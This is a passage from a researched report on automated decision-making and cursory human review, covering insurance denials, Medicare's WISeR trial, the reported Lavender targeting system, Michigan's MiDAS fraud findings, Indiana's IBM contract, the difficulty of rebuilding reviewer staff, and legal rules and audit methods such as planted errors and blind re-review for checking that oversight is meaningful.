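| Wrong refusals | 60 | 600 |
| Appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals reversed | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 20 | 560 |

Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the clinic may have sent new information. Cigna says its medical directors overturn refusals when someone shows that the service was necessary, and that clinics can get some claims paid by resubmitting them with a different code. But van Terheyden's first appeal failed even though the refusal was wrong.

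High reversal rates are still a good reason to investigate. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House committee raised the rate of successful appeals with Cigna as a sign that patients might be paying for care their insurance should cover. Only a quality assurance sample that includes refusals nobody appealed could show how many patients are doing so.

### Paying contractors for care they avert

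In January 2026, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-state trial that pays technology companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality. In the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), the companies use AI and other tools to check requests for selected services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud. The trial applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which has long required prior authorisation for few services.

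CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision against a request, which protects patients from a refusal by software alone. But the clinician works for a company that earns more when requests are refused. Suppose the company gets 10% of the money saved on a $6,000 procedure. A clinician who spends one minute on a request the software flagged and refuses it earns the company $600, while one who spends half an hour on the file and approves the procedure earns it nothing and costs it half an hour's pay.

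The quality adjustment could offset this if it penalises wrong refusals heavily enough. The companies' approval rates can't show whether it does, because a company that approves 90% of requests could still be careless with the rest. A sample of refusals, with the time clinicians spent on each, would be more informative.

### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation of review in seconds comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. The system reportedly marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

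Abraham's account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been directly involved in using AI to select targets. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the military had examined a sample of several hundred targets and found the system was right about 90% of the time.

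The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law.

If the officers are right, what they checked matters more than how long it took. Twenty seconds may well be enough to confirm that a target is male, but that check can't distinguish a fighter from a male civilian whom the system marked by mistake. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been marked by mistake, though the military did not attack everyone on it. Unlike a wrongly refused insurance claim, an airstrike can't be reversed on appeal.

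The evidence for Lavender's 20-second figure is also weaker than the evidence for Cigna's 1.2 seconds. ProPublica had internal documents, and lawyers in the Cigna case can question witnesses under oath. The Lavender figure is an estimate from anonymous officers, and it may not describe every unit or every stage of the war. Records of which intelligence files the officers opened, and how often they rejected a target, would test both accounts much better.

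## Why staffing cuts made for automation are hard to reverse

An agency can switch off a program in an afternoon, but replacing the staff who used to do the work takes much longer. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. It then took two years to re-examine the old cases, and the main lawsuit lasted until 2024.

### Michigan lays off a third of its staff

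In 2012 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) laid off 432 people, 255 of them permanent full-time employees and 177 part-time temporary workers. About 800 remained, according to Wyant in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, and the agency expected to save about $35 million a year. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, a computer system that could find someone guilty of benefit fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the file. The old mainframe had required a person to review each accusation.

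Accounts differ on the reason for the layoffs. The agency said it needed fewer supplemental staff, whose jobs depended on federal unemployment funds, because unemployment had fallen since the recession. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, lists cutting more than 400 workers as one of the new system's three objectives. The fall in unemployment explains the supplemental layoffs well, since the agency had brought those workers in to handle the recession's rush of claims. It explains the loss of 255 permanent employees less well, though federal money for their posts may also have shrunk. Automation therefore probably accounts for some but not all of the 432 layoffs.

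The layoffs also can't fully explain the agency's poor service. In August 2012, before the permanent staff left, it was already answering fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls to its customer lines.

MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 in a 13-week quarter before he was laid off, and nothing for the rest of it. The computer spread his earnings over the whole quarter, so he appeared to have earned about $724 a week while claiming benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000. According to the lawsuit, quoted by Bridge Magazine, any person who looked at the file could easily have seen the error.

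Fraud cases rose from 10,535 in 2012, before the layoffs, to 23,385 in 2014, after them. If the agency still had 800 staff in 2014, the number of cases per employee rose from about 9 to about 29. The remaining staff could not have investigated all the 2014 cases in the old way without dropping much of their other work.

### Two years of checking old cases

The agency's director turned off the automatic findings around August 2015 because staff had warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The next month, a federal official told the director that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". The director replied that agency staff had found no such rule.

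Restoring human decisions for new cases was quicker than reviewing the old ones. The first results of the review, released in December 2016, covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and showed a 93% error rate among those the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). Michigan's unemployment agency had finished the review by August 2017, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the totals.

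| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most of the people cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The percentages are therefore error rates for accusations of fraud, not for overpayments. The distinction mattered a great deal to claimants because Michigan charged a penalty for fraud of up to four times the overpayment.

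Cases that involved an investigator were reversed much less often, but their 44% reversal rate is still very high. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the table can't show how many errors the investigators prevented. The state's figures also don't show how long investigators had for each case, so MiDAS is better evidence about decisions with no human review than about decisions with rushed review.

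Michigan's governor signed the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 522* (2016) in January 2017, and it took effect that April. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* describes it as barring penalties for a discrepancy found by computer unless a person at the agency has examined the evidence of an intentional violation. This made permanent a practice the agency had adopted 17 months earlier, but requiring human examination does not itself fund more examiners.

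According to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 claimants, who had waited nearly nine years. The agency had earlier begun refunding $20.8 million. It put the savings from its layoffs at $35 million a year, which would have covered both sums in about 14 months. The agency's costs never included the bankruptcies and lost homes of people it had wrongly accused, so an official looking only at these figures could conclude that the cuts had been worthwhile.

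Michigan fully launched a replacement unemployment system, MiUI, on 9 November 2026 (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026). Its estimated cost is $78 million, on top of the more than $45 million spent on MiDAS (Kohl, *Automated Stategraft*). Officials want the new system to handle routine steps so that staff can focus more on complex claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). That is a sensible use of staff if the agency has enough of them, since complex claims take longer. The agency had become faster in the year before the launch, but accuracy remained a concern (Moody on the Market, *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*).

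### Indiana cancels a contract

Indiana abandoned its automation project sooner. It had hired IBM under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise how it decided who qualified for welfare. The state ended the contract less than three years in, according to Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), a summary from the state's court service. Applicants had complained of long waits and lost documents. The share of claims that the system mishandled had risen from 4.38% to 18.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract*.

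IBM's system had reached about two thirds of Indiana's counties, so researchers could compare those counties with the rest. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* used records of nearly 3 million people and found that enrolment was down 15% for food aid, 24% for cash aid and 4% for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, one year after automation. The people who lost benefits they already had tended to be needier.

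Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state disbanded the system. Some people may have found other insurance or stopped qualifying. But a family that gave up after its documents were lost would not necessarily hear that the state had replaced the system.

### The smaller budget becomes the starting point

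Suppose an agency has 300 trained reviewers, each costing £40,000 a year, and cuts them to 200 because it expects software to do a third of the work. Its annual budget for reviewers falls from £12 million to £8 million. If the software does less than expected, the agency has to ask for the £4 million back, which is a 50% increase on its new budget even though the original cut was 33%. By then the finance ministry will have allocated the money elsewhere.

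Departments that want to restore staff also face demands for further savings. The UK's 2025 Spending Review set targets for all departments to cut their administration budgets by at least 11% in real terms by 2028–29 and 16% by 2029–30, according to the National Audit Office. Those targets aren't specific to automation, and administration budgets don't pay for every reviewer. But a department that has to find more savings every year will struggle to argue for reversing an earlier cut.

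Cutting posts is also expensive. The National Audit Office reports that more than 8,500 civil servants will leave under current exit schemes by March 2027, at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 each. If a reviewer's salary is £40,000 a year, a department needs about 19 months of saved salary to recover that. If it finds after a year that it still needs the reviewer, it has lost money on the cut even before it pays to recruit a replacement.

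MiDAS also brought in money for Michigan's agency. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. Putting reviewers back would have raised costs and reduced that income, much of which came from people the agency should not have accused.

### Six years to replace a hundred reviewers

Even if it had the money, the agency with 200 reviewers couldn't quickly get back to 300. Suppose it realises its mistake immediately and starts a class of 50 recruits every year. Training takes two years, every recruit qualifies, and 10% of trained reviewers leave at the end of each year.

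| End of year | Trained reviewers left | Newly qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 2 | 162 | 50 | 212 |
| 3 | 191 | 50 | 241 |
| 4 | 217 | 50 | 267 |
| 5 | 240 | 50 | 290 |
| 6 | 261 | 50 | 311 |

The number of reviewers falls to 162 before the first class of trainees qualifies and doesn't pass 300 until the end of year six. The original cut could have taken one meeting and a few months' notice.

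The time needed to rebuild depends heavily on how many reviewers leave each year. With 10% leaving annually, an agency with 300 reviewers before the cut already needed 30 recruits a year to maintain its staff. If it could train only 30 a year after the cut, its staff would approach 300 but never reach it. If heavier workloads raised annual departures to 15%, training 50 recruits a year would not bring the staff back to 300 until year eleven.

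Recruits also take up the time of the people they are supposed to relieve. In the second year the agency has 180 trained reviewers and 100 trainees. If each trainee needs a fifth of a reviewer's time, supervision takes the time of 20 reviewers and leaves 160 for the files, just over half the original number. This gives a manager under pressure to clear cases a reason to postpone training, which prolongs the shortage. The UK Home Office did train its asylum recruits in 2023, but it suspended checks on finished decisions so that its specialists could help the recruits.

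Meanwhile, if 300,000 cases arrive each year and each reviewer can properly decide 1,000, the hypothetical agency's backlog grows by 100,000 cases in the first year and another 120,000 in the second. By the end of year six it reaches about 410,000. The agency's 311 reviewers can then keep up with new cases, but they can clear only about 11,000 old ones in the following year. If the agency keeps training 50 people a year, it clears the backlog near the end of year thirteen.

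Few ministers would wait that long. The agency would more likely ask its 180 reviewers to decide all 300,000 cases, cutting the time for each to 60% of what it had been. New recruits would then learn hurried review as the normal way to do the job.

Michigan's re-examination of fraud cases was a backlog of this kind. If each of the 62,784 cases had taken an hour, one employee working 1,400 hours a year would have needed about 45 years to review them all. According to Louisville Public Media (2017), Indiana said that reversing its project had also meant paying staff overtime to review and correct errors.

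All this assumes the cut was a mistake. If the agency needs 220 reviewers with the software, instead of the forecast 200, it has enough people by the end of year three. It can also recover faster by rehiring the people it let go. If 60 of the 100 return at once, the total never falls below 210 and passes 300 at the end of year four, two years sooner. But former reviewers find other jobs, so fewer are available to return with each month that passes.

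### Knowledge and skill

A new reviewer can't fully replace one with fifteen years' experience, even though both add one to the headcount. An experienced reviewer may remember that one employer always reports wages late, or that a certain error appeared the last time the agency changed its software. Little of this knowledge is in the manual. The National Audit Office lists keeping the best people while weaker performers leave as one of the difficulties of exit schemes. The risk of losing the best reviewers is greatest when departures are voluntary, because good reviewers can find other work most easily.

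In Michigan, the remaining staff's knowledge helped end the automatic fraud findings. A law professor who represented claimants told Bridge Magazine that agency employees had been warning of a problem since 2014. One official, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the rules the system used to find fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". The warnings took a long time to have an effect, but an agency that had lost everyone who knew how many fraud cases were normal might have had no warnings at all.

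Grifka, a claimant, took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the agency's office three times and spoke to three different people, none of whom could correct the mistake. They may have lacked both the authority and the knowledge to do so, since they told him to fill out paperwork that someone "might look at".

The people who stay may also lose skill if software does the difficult part of their job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before the introduction with the three months after.

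Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one of these growths (adenomas) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

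It is less certain whether the doctors lost skill. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired instead. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Doctors who used AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. If the AI helped at all, as it usually does in trials, something other than lost skill probably lowered detection too.

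The study is a reason to test reviewers' unaided skill, but it can't be used to estimate how fast that skill fades, because the doctors were still performing colonoscopies every week. A reviewer who has spent five years approving drafted decisions has had much less practice at reaching one without a draft, and the agency may need that reviewer to train its recruits.

### Contracts and procedures built for fewer people

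Once an agency has reorganized its work around software, rehired reviewers may have no step at which to review decisions. Michigan's system automatically mailed monthly notices, set up payment plans and seized tax refunds. The unit that prepared files on claimants in bankruptcy had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. When claimants called the collections unit about anything other than payment, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy barred transfers between its toll-free numbers. Adding staff to either unit would not have corrected any findings unless the agency first created a step for doing so.

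The federal court described these procedures while deciding which claims could go to trial, and it had to view disputed evidence in the claimants' favour. But the accounts of the two units came from the managers who ran them.

Contracts can also make staffing cuts hard to reverse. After Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM, it moved to a "Hybrid" system, which one judge called the more expensive approach in a partial dissent summarised by Case Clips (2019). The courts awarded the state $125 million in direct damages but refused it another $36.5 million for the salaries of 98 employees hired to make up for the automated system's shortcomings.

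The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest* quotes the appeal court's reasoning that "these new positions did not exist under Modernization". The damages covered the difference between what the contract would have cost and what its replacement cost. Because the contract was based on the assumption that the state wouldn't need those 98 people, their salaries didn't count toward that difference. This is a reasonable reading of a contract, but Indiana had to pay for the extra staff itself. An agency that wants a supplier to share this risk would have to write the cost of rehiring into the agreement.

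### Errors that nobody counts

To get its reviewers back, an agency has to show that it is making mistakes without them. But reviewers are the people who find those mistakes, so the agency's own records may show fewer after a cut.

Michigan's managers looked into complaints about MiDAS. The official who led the modernisation project testified that he and Geskey had investigated whether the system tended to treat all overpayments as fraud, and "did not find that to be the case". A later review of individual files reversed 85% of the computer's findings, mostly because people had been overpaid without intending fraud, which was almost exactly the problem the first investigation had failed to find.

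Appeals revealed only part of the problem. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, and the agency later reviewed another 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so only about 7% of the total had gone through an appeal. Many people didn't know they had anything to contest, because the agency had posted its questions to online accounts they no longer used. In a 2015 class action, claimants alleged that they had never seen those notices (Associated Press, 2017).

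The 93% error rate became public because Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for an inquiry. By then the automatic findings had been switched off for 16 months. If the agency had re-examined a few hundred randomly chosen findings in early 2014, it would have discovered an error rate close to that within weeks. In a sample of 200 cases, a true rate of 85% would almost certainly have shown up as between 80% and 90%. Three or four trained people could have done the work, but the agency would have had to keep them on staff for a task that produced no decisions.

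The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases that had involved staff, found that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. This one faulty method explained most of the errors, so correcting it would have done more than adding reviewers to catch them one by one. Counting errors can therefore weaken the case for rehiring as well as strengthen it.

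### Organisations that reversed course

Some organisations have reversed cuts much faster than the invented agency. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The following month it apologised and told the staff they could stay. Their union had challenged the decision, saying calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. The bank admitted it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

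The bank could reverse its decision in about a month because the employees hadn't all left and didn't need retraining. The failure was also easy to see because unanswered calls pile up the same day. Errors in file review are harder to spot, since a wrongly approved file looks just like a correct one.

The payments company Klarna took longer to reverse course. It had largely stopped hiring in 2023, and in February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. About 15 months later, in May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna could hire people to work remotely and flexibly, in jobs that take far less training than deciding a disability claim. It reversed only part of the change, since it kept its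 AI assistant.

The two companies' cases are evidence that cuts made for automation are not always permanent. That evidence is limited because neither company was replacing reviewers. A private company can also move money to a failing department without waiting for the next budget.

An agency that can't hire may reassign the staff it has, as the US Social Security Administration did. In February 2025 it set a target of 50,000 staff, down from about 57,000, a cut of 12%. The cut was part of a wider drive to shrink the federal workforce and didn't depend on any particular software, although the agency was also expanding automated telephone service. Early on, it responded to the loss of staff by moving about 2,000 employees from other work to serving the public, and in July 2025 it put about 1,000 field office staff on its national phone line.

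Reassigning staff takes weeks instead of years because the agency already employs them. But it creates a shortage in the work they leave, since a claims specialist who is answering the phone isn't deciding claims. Head office staff also still have to learn the new job from field office colleagues, who have less time to teach it.

The agency reported that the backlog of first applications for disability benefits fell from about 1.2 million in 2024 to about 950,000 in the summer of 2025. That is good evidence that an agency can lose staff without every queue getting longer. But state offices make most of the medical decisions on these applications, and their examiners aren't among the 57,000. The backlog figure also doesn't measure how many of the decisions were right.

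Australia reversed its policy more deliberately after Robodebt, but much more slowly. In November 2023 the government services minister, Bill Shorten, said that "literally 1000s" of permanent public service jobs had been created to put staff back into the welfare system, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). Centrelink is the part of Services Australia that pays most benefits. That was eight years after the scheme began and four years after the government stopped using averaged income to raise debts.

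Court cases, a change of government and a royal commission came in between, giving ministers a public record of the harm and a political reason to pay for more staff. The government set aside only A$22 million over four years to carry out the commission's recommendations. At A$100,000 a year per job, that would employ about 55 people over that period, so the money to hire thousands must have come from elsewhere in the budget. Shorten didn't say how many of the new employees would check debts, and many may have answered calls or processed claims instead.

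The UK's welfare department hired thousands of agents for its Targeted Case Review in about three years, but it was building a new team and had dedicated funding because the government expected the reviews to pay for themselves. A team that mainly reduces wrongful refusals would find it harder to get funding on those terms, since correcting a refusal usually increases government spending.

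## Rules and tests that protect reviewers' time

An agency may need years to replace reviewers it has cut, so rules that protect reviewers' time do the most good if they are in place before the cut. Some existing rules define what counts as a human review. Others require employers to provide enough staff, to publish how many they have, or to avoid certain quotas. None of the data protection, AI or insurance rules described here sets a minimum time per decision. The nearest equivalent is the US limit of 100 cervical slides a day, which implies an average time per slide.

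### What counts as a review

EU guidelines on the GDPR, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes, require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Courts have started to apply this idea. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. Earlier that year an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in removing drivers from the app, partly because Uber hadn't explained how qualified they were. Neither ruling depended on how long anyone spent on a case.

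The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put the test into statute, and the relevant section took full effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations that do, so they could in principle add a minimum time. The intelligence services have a much looser test, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a reviewer with two seconds per file would arguably satisfy it.

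The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record how. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

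That last point conflicts with some sensible ways to save time. If a reviewer studies the 20 riskiest files and passes the other 64 without studying them, the draft guidance would treat those 64 as solely automated decisions, even if this approach catches more errors overall.

UK law now permits most decisions of that kind if the organisation adds safeguards. People must get information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human look at it again. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this later "human intervention" from human involvement before the decision. The difference greatly affects workloads. If an office has 100 reviewer hours for 1,000 decisions, each gets six minutes. If software makes all the decisions and 5% of people ask for a human, each request gets two hours. Those 50 people may get a far better review, but the other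 950 get none, and many people with a good case never ask, as the insurance appeals showed.

The ICO consulted on the draft from March to May 2026 and plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year. The regulator has reason to want more than employers' assurances. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. But when the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that employers who claimed meaningful review often could not demonstrate it.

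California's privacy regulations, which apply to existing automated decision systems from January 2027, are slightly more concrete. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

American insurance laws go further by specifying what the reviewer must consider. Under a California law in force since 2025, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary, after "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing, as Cigna did, that its program is neither AI nor an algorithm. Since July 2026, Arizona has required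 a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. In 2023, the American Medical Association called for a human to examine patients' records before any denial, and for reviewers to have no incentive to deny care.

Requiring reviewers to consider certain documents can work better than requiring them to spend a minimum number of minutes. A law that requires the doctor to consider a patient's clinical history rules out 1.2-second reviews without setting a time for every kind of claim. An inspector can also check whether the doctor opened the record. But state laws don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

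Procedural rules also need enforcement. In *AI-Generated Denials*, a 2026 article about Medicare Advantage, Ziegler argues that regulators have focused too much on how insurers make the first decision and too little on holding them accountable for the result. Ziegler wants insurers to disclose more about their denials and patients to have easier access to appeals. Disclosure would also help protect reviewers' time, since outsiders can't challenge a time budget they don't know about.

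### Staffing, disclosure and quotas

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That support plausibly includes time, but the Act doesn't mention it there. For systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, "at least two natural persons" must generally confirm a match separately. This rule is unusual in setting a number of reviewers, but both could still be rushed.

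These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An agency that cuts its reviewers in 2026 therefore has more than a year before the oversight duty applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that employers will have to inform or consult workers, which would give reviewers a chance to object to a planned caseload.

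The EU's Platform Work Directive is more direct about staffing. Companies that manage drivers, couriers and other workers through an app must provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions about them. Those overseers need the authority to override the system, and employers may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Rules like these would have helped the Polish job-centre advisers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. They will have to decide what "sufficient" means. One simple test is whether the available reviewer time covers the time proper reviews take.

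For content moderation, the EU relies on public disclosure. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report regularly how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and what qualifications, training and support they have. In 2023, Reuters used the first of these reports to show that X had 2,294 moderators, compared with 16,974 at YouTube and 6,125 at TikTok.

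The number of moderators alone doesn't show how long they have for each post. Suppose a platform has 1,000 moderators who each review posts for six hours a day. They have an average of 30 seconds per post if they decide 720,000 posts a day, and five minutes if they decide 72,000. The platforms don't have to publish the hours worked or the number of posts that moderators check and leave up, so outsiders can't do this calculation reliably.

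A few American laws restrict quotas themselves. Since 2022, California has barred chain pharmacies from setting quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's licence. Pharmacists check whether a prescription is safe before a patient gets it, so the law protects a kind of review. California's warehouse law forbids only quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules. Neither law requires employers to hire more people, so a pharmacist with no quota may still have a long queue.

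Since 1998, US law has also barred the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, from using enforcement results "to impose or suggest production quotas or goals" for its employees. That rule covers outcomes, such as the amount of tax an employee assesses. Unlike a limit on the number of cases, a similar ban in insurance would cover the alleged instruction to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the software's prediction.

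### Planting errors with known answers

Laws that require "meaningful" or "sufficient" review leave organisations to find out whether their own review qualifies. The most direct way is to put wrong outputs in the queue on purpose and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. According to the EDPS, screeners learn at once whether they spotted it.

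Researchers have used these results to study working conditions as well as individuals. Using records from an international airport, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* that screeners detected fewer projected threats late in a stint when bags were arriving quickly. An agency could look for the same pattern on days with high caseloads.

But the scores can mislead if the test is small or too easy. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results over time and using a large library of representative threats. It also recommends adjusting the scores for difficulty, since a gun seen from the side is easier to recognise than one seen end-on. Projected images also test only part of the checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake weapons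 and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

An office can use planted errors, but not override logs, to distinguish a good tool from a lack of review. The two offices from the start of this account each handled 1,000 files and recorded ten overrides, all correct. Each office now adds 50 planted errors.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of real files | 10 | 10 |
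| Planted errors caught | 42 of 50 (84%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Estimated real errors | 10 ÷ 0.84 = 12 | 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 2 | 90 |

Office A has a good tool and attentive reviewers, while Office B has a much worse tool and almost no review. The estimates of real errors are rough, but their ranges are far apart. Allowing only for chance in the planted results, Office A had between 11 and 14 real errors and Office B had between about 47 and 230.

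The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the office plants misplaced decimal points but the software's real mistakes are missing payslips, it will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. The best test cases are therefore the software's own past errors, with the personal details changed. Fifty planted errors would also raise the share of wrong files in Office A from 1.2% to about 6%, and people are better at finding errors when errors are common. Spreading the 50 over 5,000 files would reduce this effect.

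A planted error must never reach a real applicant. The office can use fictional people, or have the system block the decision after the reviewer signs it.

### Re-examining finished cases blind

Planted errors measure what reviewers notice. To estimate how many real decisions are wrong, someone has to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the first result. A checker who sees a signed approval may defer to it, just as the reviewer deferred to the software. The EDPS describes both approaches under the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person either checks the first person's decision or makes an independent one.

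If a second reviewer takes 20 minutes per file, re-examining 200 files takes about 67 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. If 10 of the 200 turn out to be wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. That estimate is accurate enough to spot a serious problem, but not to compare two well-run teams.

Two careful people can also disagree when neither is clearly wrong. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) asked three experienced radiologists to reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The radiologists had major disagreements with a colleague's original report in 26% of cases, and with their own earlier reports in 32%. A third person should therefore settle disagreements before anyone counts them as errors. It would also help to re-examine some files from before the software arrived, because the office needs to know how many of those were wrong.

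The EDPS notes that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and does nothing for people whose files weren't chosen. It recommends taking larger samples where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. The office then has to weight the results to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose it checks 100 of 900 high-confidence files and finds 2 errors, then checks all 100 low-confidence files and finds 20. The raw rate is 22 in 200, or 11%. But 2 errors in 100 high-confidence files suggest about 18 in all 900, so the weighted estimate is about 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%.

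The person who re-examines files should not report to the manager responsible for output. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

### Reading time and overrides together

Logs take less work than either test because most case software already records when a file opens and closes. An audit of Viogén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats that as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement. Logs showing whether officers spent ten seconds or half an hour on those cases would help answer that question.

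Average time per file hides too much, though. Suppose two reviewers each average five minutes per file. One never overrides the software. The other overrides 10% of files and spends 35 minutes on each, which leaves 1 minute 40 seconds for each accepted file. The first may be reading carefully but afraid to disagree, while the second corrects the obvious errors and barely looks at the rest. Managers should log the time spent on accepted and overridden files separately, and record which documents the reviewer opened.

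The ICO suggested a similar approach in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator wanted organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its output. It also said reviewers should face no penalty for overriding the system.

A target that simply counts files penalises reviewers for overriding, unless they get credit for the extra time it takes. If accepting a file takes 5 minutes and overriding one takes 35, an override should count as seven files. A reviewer who accepts 42 files and overrides 6 in a seven-hour day would then meet a target of 84 points. Without the credit, the same work would count as 48 files and miss a target of 60.

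The credit for an override has to roughly match the time it takes. If each override earned ten points instead of seven, the reviewer could override 6 files, accept only 24 and go home 90 minutes early. Some reviewers would find reasons to override correct outputs. The blind sample should therefore include overridden files as well as accepted ones.

### Testing at the planned caseload

An organisation can use these methods before it cuts any posts. The Dutch Data Protection Authority advises organisations to test an algorithm with its human reviewers before it goes live, and to find out then how much time they need. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025 and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). A finance ministry could also require that the saving stay out of the budget until the test is complete.

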